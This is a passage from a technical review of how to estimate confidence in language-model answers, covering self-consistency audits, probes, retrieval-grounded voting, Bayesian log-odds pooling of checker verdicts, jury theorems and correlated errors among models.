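Semantic entropy falls from the best of the three untrained scores to about chance or below. This is partly because the researchers selected errors with no variation in meaning, while some right answers do vary. But the other scores also got worse, even though the selection didn't put them at the same disadvantage. Tan and colleagues also found that larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer errors that vary, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If that pattern holds, repetition will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

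### Ding's audit

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) is the largest test of repetition as a confidence score. Fifty-three "runners", members of a graduate computer science course, each drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, for a total of 265,000 samples. Half the results were for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. The rest were for AIME, a mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The runners compared the smallest model (nano) with the middle one (mini); mini using step-by-step reasoning with mini not using it; and mini with the full gpt-4.1.

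This gave 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark. For each, Ding calculated the rank correlation between self-consistency and whether the majority answer was right. All 12 correlations were positive, from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. Because an answer is either right or wrong, the correlation would be somewhat below 1 even if self-consistency perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones. The strongest model in the family, gpt-4.1, had the lowest correlation on both benchmarks.

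The GPQA results show what a threshold of 80% agreement would do:

| Model | Majority answers that are wrong | Share with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| gpt-4.1-mini with step-by-step reasoning | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| gpt-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

With gpt-4.1, the threshold withholds nearly a quarter of the answers but reduces the error rate only from 52% to 48%. The model's repeated answers agreed more often than mini's (89% on average against 82%) but were no more accurate. Ding suggests that later training may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but the study doesn't test this.

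Many of the errors were systematic. On 28% of the GPQA questions, gpt-4.1 was confidently wrong for every runner who tried them, even though the runners wrote their own prompts. Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, mini's majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and it chose the same content under every order on only 35% of them. The confidence intervals for the two accuracy figures overlap, but both models also chose option D less often than chance would predict, whatever it contained.

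On 50 GPQA questions, mini's self-consistency had a correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but the margins of error were too wide to rank them. Agreement was more useful for saving money than for predicting correctness, because stopping once the answers agreed cut the number of samples by 60% without raising the error rate.

The audit has weaknesses. The runners did not log which version of each model they used, and they may have shared code. Some GPQA questions seem to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer listed as correct, which inflates the count of confident errors. Ding reran part of the comparison with a logged version, on only 48 questions, and again found higher agreement for gpt-4.1 than for mini at the same accuracy.

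### Newer models

The logged version of gpt-4.1 dates from April 2025, and the audit includes no models trained to reason at length. Ding did a small check on three newer Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. Among answers with at least 80% agreement, Claude Haiku 4.5 was wrong 43% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 20% and Opus 4.7 36%. Again the largest model agreed with itself most without being the most accurate. (Some of the errors also recurred between the two companies' models, a separate problem for panels of models.)

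Later tests on other tasks also found wrong answers among the unanimous ones. In a test on legal documents in *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer in all 12 runs on 77 of 93 items. Of those unanimous answers, 14% were wrong, compared with 19% of its answers overall. For Claude Sonnet 5, 8% of unanimous answers were wrong, compared with 15% overall. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested six language models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 1,700 hard questions, with the options in eight different orders. The models' overall error rates were about 28 to 44%, and the paper reports that even unanimous answers were frequently wrong.

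Shuffling the answer options is a stricter test than repeating the question. Song and colleagues also tested 12 models designed to output a probability for each listed option. Given the same question eight times, these models made the same choice every time on 92 to 100% of the questions. But they gave at least one wrong answer on 23 to 64% of the questions they had first answered correctly when the order of the options changed.

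Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off to isolate its effect. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on a set of mathematics problems, the chance rose from 30% to 49%. But reasoning also reduced the number of errors, so self-consistency became only slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The smaller model's AUROC on those problems was 0.95 without reasoning and 0.92 with it.

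Those AUROCs are much better than Ding's results would suggest, partly because the types of question differ. On a four-option test, a model that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time, and no score based on its output can separate lucky guesses from knowledge. Althoubi estimates that 53% of Gemma 3 12B's right answers on GPQA were lucky, which limits AUROC to 0.735 (the measured value was 0.605). Repetition is more informative when there are many possible wrong answers, because guesses are then less likely to agree.

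Althoubi also tried weighting each vote by its confidence, but this gave no significant improvement over plain majority voting in any of 280 combinations of method, model and dataset. A combination of six scores fitted to one family of models usually still ranked another family's answers fairly well, but its calibration could be much worse. The version fitted to Gemma 3 had an ECE of 0.34 on Olmo 3 models, compared with 0.10 for the version fitted to Olmo 3. A threshold chosen for one model may therefore be wrong for another, even when the scores still rank its answers well.

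Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) re-analyzed Ding's data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, and their results support the view that fixed misconceptions cause most false agreement. For each question, they estimated which wrong answers the model tended to give and simulated independent draws from those tendencies. The simulation reproduced 81 to 93% of the agreement behind wrong majorities on GPQA, 59 to 78% on AIME, and essentially all of it for five newer open models. The shortfall on AIME may come from differences between the runners' prompts, since allowing the tendencies to vary from run to run was enough to account for it.

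### Adding a probe to entropy

When many right and wrong answers all have zero semantic entropy, a threshold can't separate them. If 500 answers have zero entropy and 100 of them are wrong, the strictest threshold that accepts any answers still has a selective risk of 20%, and the only way to get below that is to withhold all 500.

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found such clusters in Qwen3 4B's answers to trivia questions. To address this, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that used the model's activations as it processed each question to predict whether its answer would be right. A second classifier combined the probe's output with the entropy score into one score. The probe gave different scores to answers that all had zero entropy, and the wrong ones often had higher estimated risk.

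| Model | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

Phillips and colleagues then set a target error rate, chose the threshold that met it on one set of questions, and measured the error rate on another. With entropy alone, Ministral's error rate on biomedical questions could not be brought below 15% without withholding nearly every answer, and at strict targets it was well above the target. With the combined score, the error rate stayed much closer to the target. A developer using Ministral who saw only the earlier figures would have chosen entropy and ignored the probe.

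The combination did not reliably improve semantic entropy on the medical exam questions, the hardest of the three datasets. The researchers also trained both classifiers on the same examples, which makes the combination look slightly better than it is. All four models are small, and the probe needs labelled answers. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that the probe will do worse on new subjects. On self-consistent errors, probes trained on one dataset and tested on the other had AUROCs of only 0.69 to 0.79.

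### Copied text in search agents

Token probability has a different problem in *search agents*, models that look up documents over several steps before answering. Each document the agent retrieves becomes part of the text it is continuing. When the agent copies a name from a document, the name gets a high probability because it already appears in that text, whether or not it answers the question. *Beyond Confidence* (Kook, So and colleagues, 2026) calls this *copy inflation*.

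They measured it in Tongyi-DeepResearch, an open search agent, on a benchmark of hard search questions. Copied tokens were typically about 1.6 times as probable as other tokens, and in the median run 93% of the content tokens also appeared in the retrieved documents. A confidence score based on token probability barely fell on impossible questions, averaging 87% of its peak even where all eight runs were wrong. Removing the documents lowered the probability of copied tokens about twice as much as that of other tokens, which supports the explanation. But leaving copied tokens out of the score made it vary more between runs, and it was still no better at picking the correct ones, so copying can't be the only problem.

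Their repair ignores token probability and checks the answer against the retrieval log, the record of documents the agent fetched. Each run's weight is the share of the distinct words in its final answer that appear in the best-matching document:

weight = max over documents d of |words in answer ∩ words in d| / |words in answer|

The answer with the largest total weight wins. If three runs give one answer with a weight of 0.5 each, and two runs give another with a weight of 0.9 each, the second answer wins by 1.8 to 1.5, although majority voting would choose the first.

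With eight runs per question, Tongyi-DeepResearch scored 62.0% with simple majority voting, 65.7% with votes weighted by token probability and 71.1% with this *retrieval-grounded voting*. Across five models and four benchmarks, it always matched or beat the other two methods, though its lead was often only about a point. Most of the gain for Tongyi-DeepResearch came from questions where only one or two of the eight runs were right. On those, retrieval-grounded voting chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 49% for weighting by token probability.

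Kook and colleagues use the weights to choose between answers but don't test a threshold for abstaining. The weights separated right runs from wrong ones better than token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.91 against 0.84, so they could serve as a confidence score. The method chose a wrong answer on 26 of the 616 questions that at least one run answered correctly. In 24 of these, a wrong run had found documents on the right topic but drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Word overlap also doesn't show whether the documents are true, so a false statement in a document raises the weight of every run that copies it.

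## How much agreement between independent sources should count

Ten matching answers from one model may all repeat the same misconception. Agreement from a second source whose errors are independent of the model's is better evidence, because a false claim is then accepted only if both sources get it wrong. Bayes' rule shows how much each source's verdict should change the probability of a claim.

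### Adding up verdicts

In the example of 1,000 claims, 700 are true and 300 are false, so the odds that a claim is true are 2.33 to 1 before anyone checks it. The checker accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so it is 4.5 times as likely to accept a true claim as a false one, and 4.5 is the *likelihood ratio* of an acceptance. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio, giving odds of 10.5 to 1, or a probability of 91.3%, which matches the 630 true claims among the 690 accepted. A rejection has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.8, or one-eighth, and lowers the probability to 23%.

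Suppose a second checker with the same error rates also accepts the claim. Another factor of 4.5 raises the odds to 47 to 1, or 97.9%. Logarithms turn these multiplications into a sum with one term per source:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log LR₁ + log LR₂ + …

where each LR is the likelihood ratio of the verdict that the source gave. In natural logarithms, the prior contributes 0.85, each acceptance adds 1.50 and each rejection subtracts 2.08. A rejection counts for more because this checker rarely rejects a true claim.

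The sum is exact under three premises:

- The system knows each source's reliability, meaning how often it accepts true claims and how often it accepts false ones.
- The sources are conditionally independent. The first checker accepts 60 of the 300 false claims, and the second must accept 20% of those 60, the same share as of any other false claims. The two will still agree more often than chance over all 1,000 claims, since both tend to accept true ones.
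- Every source has judged the same claim. A page about Fosse's Nobel Prize and a page about another of his prizes don't corroborate each other.

Language models often don't judge independently of one another. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine was equivalent to only two or three independent judges.

### Choosing a quorum

A system with several checkers needs a rule for how many must accept a claim. Suppose three independent checkers each accept 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The chance that at least two accept a claim is then 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2% if it is true, and 0.2³ + 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 10.4% if it is false. The same method gives the other rows.

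| Rule | True accepted | False accepted | Coverage | Selective risk | Missed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 630 | 60 | 69% | 8.7% | 70 |
| Two of two | 567 | 12 | 57.9% | 2.1% | 133 |
| At least one of three | 699 | 146 | 84.6% | 17.3% | 1 |
| At least two of three | 680 | 31 | 71.2% | 4.4% | 20 |
| Three of three | 510 | 2 | 51.3% | 0.5% | 190 |

Accepting an answer only when at least two of three checkers accept it roughly halves the false acceptances of a single checker and cuts missed answers from 70 to 20. A stricter threshold on one checker's score can't reduce both kinds of error.

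Choosing how many checkers must accept a claim sets a probability threshold. A claim is 99.5% likely to be true if all three checkers accept it, 85.5% if two do, 14% if one does and 0.5% if none do. A 75% threshold therefore requires at least two acceptances, and a 90% threshold requires all three. If a false acceptance loses 3 points, requiring at least two acceptances scores 587 points and requiring all three scores 503. If it loses 9 points, the scores are 400 and 489.

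*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) compared such rules for deciding which speakers at city council meetings were members of the public. Requiring two classifiers to agree gave the highest precision, with 93% of the speakers they labelled as public actually being so. Accepting a "public" label from either of two classifiers found the most public speakers, 85.4% of them. A majority of three gave the best balance and was right 87.7% of the time, against 84.7 to 86.7% for the individual classifiers. If the three had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time, but all three ran on the same model.

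*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same multiplication to a commercial design that passes a model's output through several layers of checks. It calculates the overall miss rate as the product of the layers' miss rates. Two layers that each miss 5% of false outputs would together miss 0.25%, provided their misses are independent. Some of the checks compare extracted values with the source document without using a language model, which should make shared errors less likely. But the case study uses illustrative figures, so it doesn't test the multiplication.

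### The Condorcet jury theorem

The classic argument for majority voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, in 1785. Suppose an odd number n of jurors vote independently on a question with two possible answers, and each is right with the same probability p. The majority is right with probability

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k jurors out of n. If p is above one-half, P(n) rises with n and approaches 1. With p = 0.7, it is 78% for three jurors, 84% for five and 92% for eleven. If p is below one-half, the majority gets worse as the jury grows. As *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) points out, the theorem also assumes that every voter picks one of the two options, so nobody abstains.

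Condorcet concluded that larger groups are more reliable and that very large ones are almost infallible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes both conclusions as controversial. In a working paper of the same title, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that the premises of independence and competence are hard to satisfy together. Suppose several models are each right 70% of the time because they do well on easy questions and badly on hard ones. If the same questions are hard for all of them, their errors over the whole set are not independent. Their errors might be independent on the hard questions alone, but each model may be right less than half the time on those.

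*A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2002) replaces Condorcet's assumption that votes are independent with a model in which every vote depends on one shared body of evidence. If that evidence is misleading, adding jurors who read it well doesn't help.

Condorcet's theorem gives the reliability of a majority before anyone has seen the votes, but a system decides after seeing them. List shows in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* that the probability that the majority is right, given the votes, depends on the jurors' competence, the prior and the margin of votes. The size of the jury and the percentage in favour make no further difference, because each vote on one side cancels one on the other. At p = 0.7 and even prior odds, a vote of 8 to 6 gives a probability of 84.5%, the same as a vote of 2 to 0. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's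 jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* compares this 84.5% with the 93.8% reliability of a 14-member panel before the vote.

The cancellation works only if the jurors are equally reliable on true and false claims. The checkers in the running example are not, so a vote of 2 to 1 gives 85.5% and a vote of 3 to 2 only 77%. The cancellation also requires knowing p. Romeijn and Atkinson, in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, show that jury size matters again when competence is uncertain. If p is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 100%, a margin of two votes gives 87.5% at 2 to 0, about 70% at 8 to 6 and only 56% at 100 to 98, because such an even split suggests the jurors are barely better than chance.

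Some dissent is normal even in an ideal panel. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers will disagree with it in about 61% of votes. All 20 would give the right answer only 12% of the time, so a rule that required unanimity would withhold an answer about 88% of the time.

### Counting votes when sources are silent

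Many systems accept a claim once enough sources assert it, regardless of how many stay silent. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) shows why the silent sources matter, using an example in which each source asserts a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, like the checkers above, but only 20% of claims are true. If two of three sources assert a claim, the odds that it is true are 0.25 × 4.5 × 4.5 × 1/8, or 0.63 to 1, which is a probability of 39%. If two of six assert it, the four silent sources each divide the odds by eight, and the probability is 0.1%. A rule that requires only two assertions accepts the claim in both cases.

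| Sources consulted | Probability of a claim that exactly two assert | Assertions needed for a probability of 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83.5% | 2 |
| 3 | 39% | 3 |
| 4 | 7% | 4 |
| 5 | 1% | 4 |
| 6 | 0.1% | 5 |

A fixed vote count therefore sets a probability threshold that falls as the system consults more sources, an effect Wu calls *count-scale drift*. A developer who adds sources for safety but still requires two votes makes the system less safe, because a false claim has a 4% chance of collecting two votes from two sources and a 34% chance of collecting at least two from six. The drift is faster with better sources, since their silence is stronger evidence against a claim. If sources assert 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones, each silence divides the odds that the claim is true by 19.

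Sources of unequal quality need unequal weights, and putting them in the right order is not enough. The correct weight is proportional to the *log-odds gain*, the difference between the log likelihood ratio of an assertion and that of a silence. Wu takes three grades of source:

| Asserts true claims | Asserts false claims | Log-odds gain | Hand-set weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35% | 0.82 | 0.3 |
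| 75% | 25% | 2.20 | 0.3 |
| 95% | 5% | 5.89 | 1.0 |

Measured by log-odds gain, the best source should count as much as seven of the weakest, but the hand-set weights make it count only slightly more than three. Suppose the rule accepts a claim when every source consulted asserts it and their weights add up to at least 1.0. Four of the weakest sources total 1.2, so the rule accepts the claim even though they multiply its odds by only 6. It withholds a claim backed by three of the middle sources, which multiply the odds by 27 but total only 0.9. Changing the threshold cannot correct this, because the rule ranks the weaker case above the stronger one.

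Some systems also add a bonus for corroboration. Wu proves that if all the weights are equal, the bonus has the same effect as lowering the threshold. In log-odds pooling, a second assertion already adds its own term, so a bonus is unnecessary.

How much a source's silence counts against a claim depends on how likely the source was to mention the claim if it were true. A complete list of Nobel laureates would include Murakami if he had won, so his absence almost proves that he didn't. An article about Norwegian fjords would leave him out whether or not he had won, so its silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds nothing to the sum. A page that the system never retrieved also adds nothing, and Wu's drift may then disappear. If a search that would normally find a confirming page returns none, that is also evidence against the claim, but it counts once, not once for every page left out.

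A document that names a rival answer should count against a candidate more than one that names no answer. Suppose that when Fosse is the right answer, 60% of documents name him, 35% name nobody and 5% name someone else. When he is the wrong answer, the shares are 10%, 35% and 55%. A document that names nobody then has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds that Fosse is right unchanged, while one that names someone else divides them by 11. A system that only records whether a document names Fosse would divide the odds by 2.25 in both cases, which is too much when the document names nobody and far too little when it names a rival.

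Wu, who works at the software company Atlassian, derived the pooling rule (including a discount for sources with a common origin) but did not deploy it. The company's running system reads up to 25 sources about a case to find the reason for its outcome and adds up the same hand-set weights of 0.3 and 1.0. All the paper's measurements come from that system, and none of the paper's experiments compares ways of combining verdicts. Wu predicts that the accuracy of accepted labels will fall as the number of sources rises. Wu could test this with the system's existing logs but has not yet done so.

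### Agreement on one answer out of many

Two sources that both answer "yes" may easily be wrong together, since there is only one wrong answer to give. Two that name the same number between 0 and 999 are much less likely to have hit on it by chance. Suppose each source is right with probability π and otherwise picks at random from m wrong answers. Two sources agree on the right answer with probability π² and on a wrong one with probability (1 − π)²/m. If they agree, the chance that they are right is as follows:

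| Wrong answers to choose from | Each source right 60% of the time | Each source right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 31% |
| 3 | 87% | 57% |
| 999 | 99.96% | 99.8% |

Sources that are usually wrong can still corroborate each other if they are right more often than chance. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) notes that with K equally attractive options, a voter needs to be right more than 1/K of the time to be useful, not more than half the time. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) weights each source's vote by log(πm/(1 − π)), where π is the source's reliability and m is the number of wrong answers available. The weight rises with m and turns negative when the source does worse than chance. In the paper's panel of nine small models, the weakest had an estimated reliability of 23% on four-option questions, so its vote counted slightly against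 whatever it chose.

The figures in the table are calculated as if errors were spread evenly over the wrong answers. If 70% of errors instead go to one popular misconception, the chance that two wrong answers match is at least 0.7², or 49%, so even a question with 999 possible wrong answers behaves like one with about two. When two sources that are each right 60% of the time agree, their answer is then correct only 82% of the time. For sources that are right 40% of the time, this drops to 48%.

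Wrong answers often cluster in this way. When two of the models in Rozza and colleagues' study were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 43% of the time, compared with about 32% if their errors had been independent. Zhang and colleagues re-analyzed Ding's repeated samples and found that evenly spread errors would explain little of the agreement on wrong answers. On AIME, where 1,000 answers are possible, they counted only about 9 to 20 competing answers.

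Agreement on an open answer is better evidence than agreement on one of four options, but removing the options also makes a test harder. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gave 18 leading models GPQA science questions without the options. The 11 models that also answered the multiple-choice version averaged 51% without options and 66% with them. Without options, all 18 models were wrong on 12.7% of the 79 questions with complete results, though this figure ranged from 3.8% to 24.1% depending on how strictly a panel of models graded the answers. No voting rule can find the right answer to a question that every model gets wrong. In the multiple-choice version, for almost every question, at least one of the models tested chose the right answer.

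### Four ways of combining verdicts

Besides counting votes and adding log-odds, a system can average its sources' probabilities or use *noisy-OR*, which multiplies the chances that each asserting source is wrong and subtracts the product from 1. In the running example, a checker's acceptance on its own implies a probability of 91.3% and its rejection 22.6%. Here is what each rule makes of two verdicts:

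| Rule | Both accept | One accepts, one rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Vote count | 2 votes | 1 vote |
| Average | 91.3% | 56.9% |
| Noisy-OR | 99.2% | 91.3% |
| Odds multiplied without correcting for the prior | 99.1% | 75.4% |
| Log-odds pooling | 97.9% | 56.8% |

Only log-odds pooling gives the correct probability in both columns. The average is almost right when the checkers disagree, but only by coincidence. Multiplying the odds directly counts the 70% prior twice, because each checker's 91.3% already includes it. When both accept, this implies a selective risk of 0.9%, less than half the true 2.1%.

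*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that the other rules answer different questions by working out when each is exact. Averaging is right when only one of the reports applies and nobody knows which. For example, if a claim about "Cambridge" is 30% likely to be true of the English city and 80% likely to be true of the American one, and both readings are equally likely, its probability is 55%. Noisy-OR gives the chance that at least one of several independent attempts succeeds. If two programs have a 30% and an 80% chance of passing a test, there is an 86% chance that at least one passes. Noisy-OR doesn't fit two documents that both name Fosse, because they are either both right or both wrong.

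Tammet and colleagues prove that averaging two probabilities and multiplying their odds always lead to the same decision at a threshold of 50%, so a test at that threshold may not show the difference between the two rules. At stricter thresholds, they can lead to different decisions. For example, two independent reports of 80%, each starting from even prior odds, average to 80% but combine to 94% when their odds are multiplied, so a system with a threshold of 90% accepts the claim only if it multiplies the odds. In a simulation that counted human review as a fifth of the loss from releasing a faulty answer, averaging two independent reports led to an avoidable loss of 0.182 per answer, compared with a minimum of 0.165.

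Tammet and colleagues show that if two sources each report log-odds twice as large as their evidence justifies, averaging the log-odds instead of adding them gives exactly the right result.

Log-odds pooling is also the rule that can err most when its assumptions fail, because enough weak assertions can produce any level of confidence. If ten of Wu's weakest sources all assert a claim with a 20% prior, its probability rises to 96%. Noisy-OR offers only slight protection, although Wu suggests it is safer because each further assertion adds less. Ten assertions that are each only 50% reliable still give 99.9% confidence.

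*Grading the Narrators* (2026) proposes a firmer limit, adapted from the methods Islamic scholars use to judge hadith, which are reports passed down through chains of narrators. Agreement between chains with no narrator in common can raise a claim's grade, but only up to a cap. At least one chain must also meet a minimum standard on its own, so ten weak sources would never be enough. The system therefore also withholds true claims that only weak sources support.

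Rozza and colleagues tested log-odds weights on 1,560 questions, most of them multiple-choice. An equal vote among their nine models was right 63.0% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the best model alone. Log-odds weights raised the group's accuracy to 73.0% when the researchers measured each model's reliability on labelled questions, and to 72.3% when they estimated it from agreement between the models alone. The second method starts with a guess at each model's reliability, uses it to estimate the right answers, re-rates the models against those estimates and repeats. Using the spread of eight samples from each model instead of a single answer raised accuracy to 76.9%. Most of the gain over the best model came from mathematics word problems.

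The pooled probabilities worked well for choosing answers but were far too high to compare with an acceptance threshold. They averaged 99.1% for answers that were right 76.9% of the time. Part of the excess came from treating each model's eight samples as eight separate pieces of evidence. Treating them as one piece lowered the average to 91.7%, which was still about 15 points too high.

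## When models share the same errors

Two independent checkers accept only 12 of the 300 false claims in the running example, because the second stops 80% of the false claims that get past the first. Language models tend to accept the same false claims, so a second model rarely stops as many as its own error rate would suggest.

### Two checkers with correlated errors

Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that two checkers accept. *False agreement* is the share that both accept:

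false agreement = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the *error correlation*. Each checker has a list with a 1 for every false claim it accepts and a 0 for every one it rejects, and ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two lists. It is 0 if the checkers' errors are independent and 1 if they accept exactly the same false claims. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the formula to split false agreement into two parts. The first, p₁·p₂, is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second comes from correlation.

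Suppose ρ is 0.4, a realistic figure for language models. Each checker in the running example accepts 20% of false claims, so false agreement is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.16, or 10.4%, which is about 31 of the 300 false claims. The same formula works for true claims if p is the share each checker accepts, here 90%. Both checkers accept 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.09, or 84.6%, which is about 592 of the 700 true claims.

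| Rule | True accepted | False accepted | Coverage | Selective risk | Missed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 630 | 60 | 69% | 8.7% | 70 |
| Two of two, independent | 567 | 12 | 57.9% | 2.1% | 133 |
| Two of two, ρ = 0.4 | 592 | 31 | 62.3% | 5.0% | 108 |
| Two of two, ρ = 1 | 630 | 60 | 69% | 8.7% | 70 |

Correlation more than doubles the selective risk, from 2.1% to 5.0%, but it reduces missed answers, because the checkers tend to reject the same true claims. The example uses a correlation of 0.4 for both true and false claims, though the two can differ. The second checker is still worth having. If a false acceptance loses 3 points, one checker scores 450, the correlated pair 499 and an independent pair 531.

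A system that treats two checkers as independent when they share errors will be overconfident. Once the first checker has accepted a claim, the second accepts it 94% of the time if it is true and 52% of the time if it is false. The second acceptance therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8, compared with 4.5 for the first. A claim that both accept is 95.0% likely to be true, but assuming independence gives 97.9%, so a system with a 97% threshold would accept claims it should withhold.

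How often two checkers both accept a false claim depends on how much their errors overlap, as well as on how accurate each one is. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of two checkers that accept 10% and 5% of false claims. The two checkers both accept the same 0.5% of false claims if their errors are independent, and the same 5% if the weaker checker also accepts every false claim that the better one does.

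### The effective number of sources

For a larger panel, a common summary is the *effective number of sources*, the number of independent sources that would carry as much information as the correlated ones in use. If there are k sources and every pair has the same error correlation ρ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from survey statistics, where ten people from one household give a pollster less information than ten strangers do. It gives the number of independent measurements whose average would have the same variance as the average of the k correlated ones. At ρ = 0.4, two checkers are equivalent to 1.43 independent ones, and nine are equivalent to 2.14. Adding more checkers can't raise the total above 1/ρ, which is 2.5 here.

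The formula describes averages, so it is only approximate for a system that adds log-odds. In the running example, one acceptance adds 1.50 to the log-odds and two correlated acceptances add 2.10, so the pair is equivalent to about 1.39 independent acceptances.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applied the formula to nine models from 2024 or 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A verdict counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. The average error correlation between two models was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Five models were already equivalent to 1.96 on average.

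The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. In a simulation that accounted for item difficulty, a majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates was right on about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best single judge was more accurate than the panel, at 84.2% against 77.7% and 91.2% against 88.7%. However, developers need labelled examples to identify the best judge, but not to take a majority vote.

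When all nine judges agreed, which happened on 319 items, they were still right 90.9% of the time, while the majority was right on only 63.1% of the rest. A system that accepted only unanimous verdicts would have cut its selective risk from 28% to 9.1%, at a coverage of 32%. If the judges' errors had been independent, though, a unanimous verdict would almost never have been wrong.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the annotators often disagreed. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators chose the same label, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation between their errors to 0.46.

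Giving the more accurate judges more weight raised the panel's accuracy only from 72.0% to 72.2%, and weighting judges by reliability estimated from agreement alone lowered it to 70.7%. The second method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, so it overestimates the reliability of judges who share errors. Rozza and colleagues gained about ten points from similar weights, but the models in their panel differed much more in quality.

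Correlations can be even higher in other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, so the three together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) cites earlier research that found typical error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an upset that nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

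### How often models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured shared errors on a much larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's (349 models, 12,032 questions) and Stanford's Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions). For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same option on questions both got wrong.

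| Leaderboard | Same wrong option | Expected if both picked a wrong option at random |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 60% | 33% |

Popular misconceptions, which mislead even unrelated models, may explain part of the excess in shared errors over the random baseline. The cause matters for finding a remedy, but an agreement rule accepts the false answer whatever the cause.

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement on wrong answers was 6.6 percentage points higher when two models came from the same company and 7.6 points higher when they shared a base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even after controlling for those factors. On Helm, agreement was about 5.5 points higher for each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy, compared with 2.2 points for sharing a company. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose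 the same option on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between them.

Shared errors also distort evaluations that use one model's answers as the answer key. That model, the judge, marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it makes the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

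In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

Ding ran a small check across two companies, comparing GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the GPQA science questions.

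| Model compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 27% |

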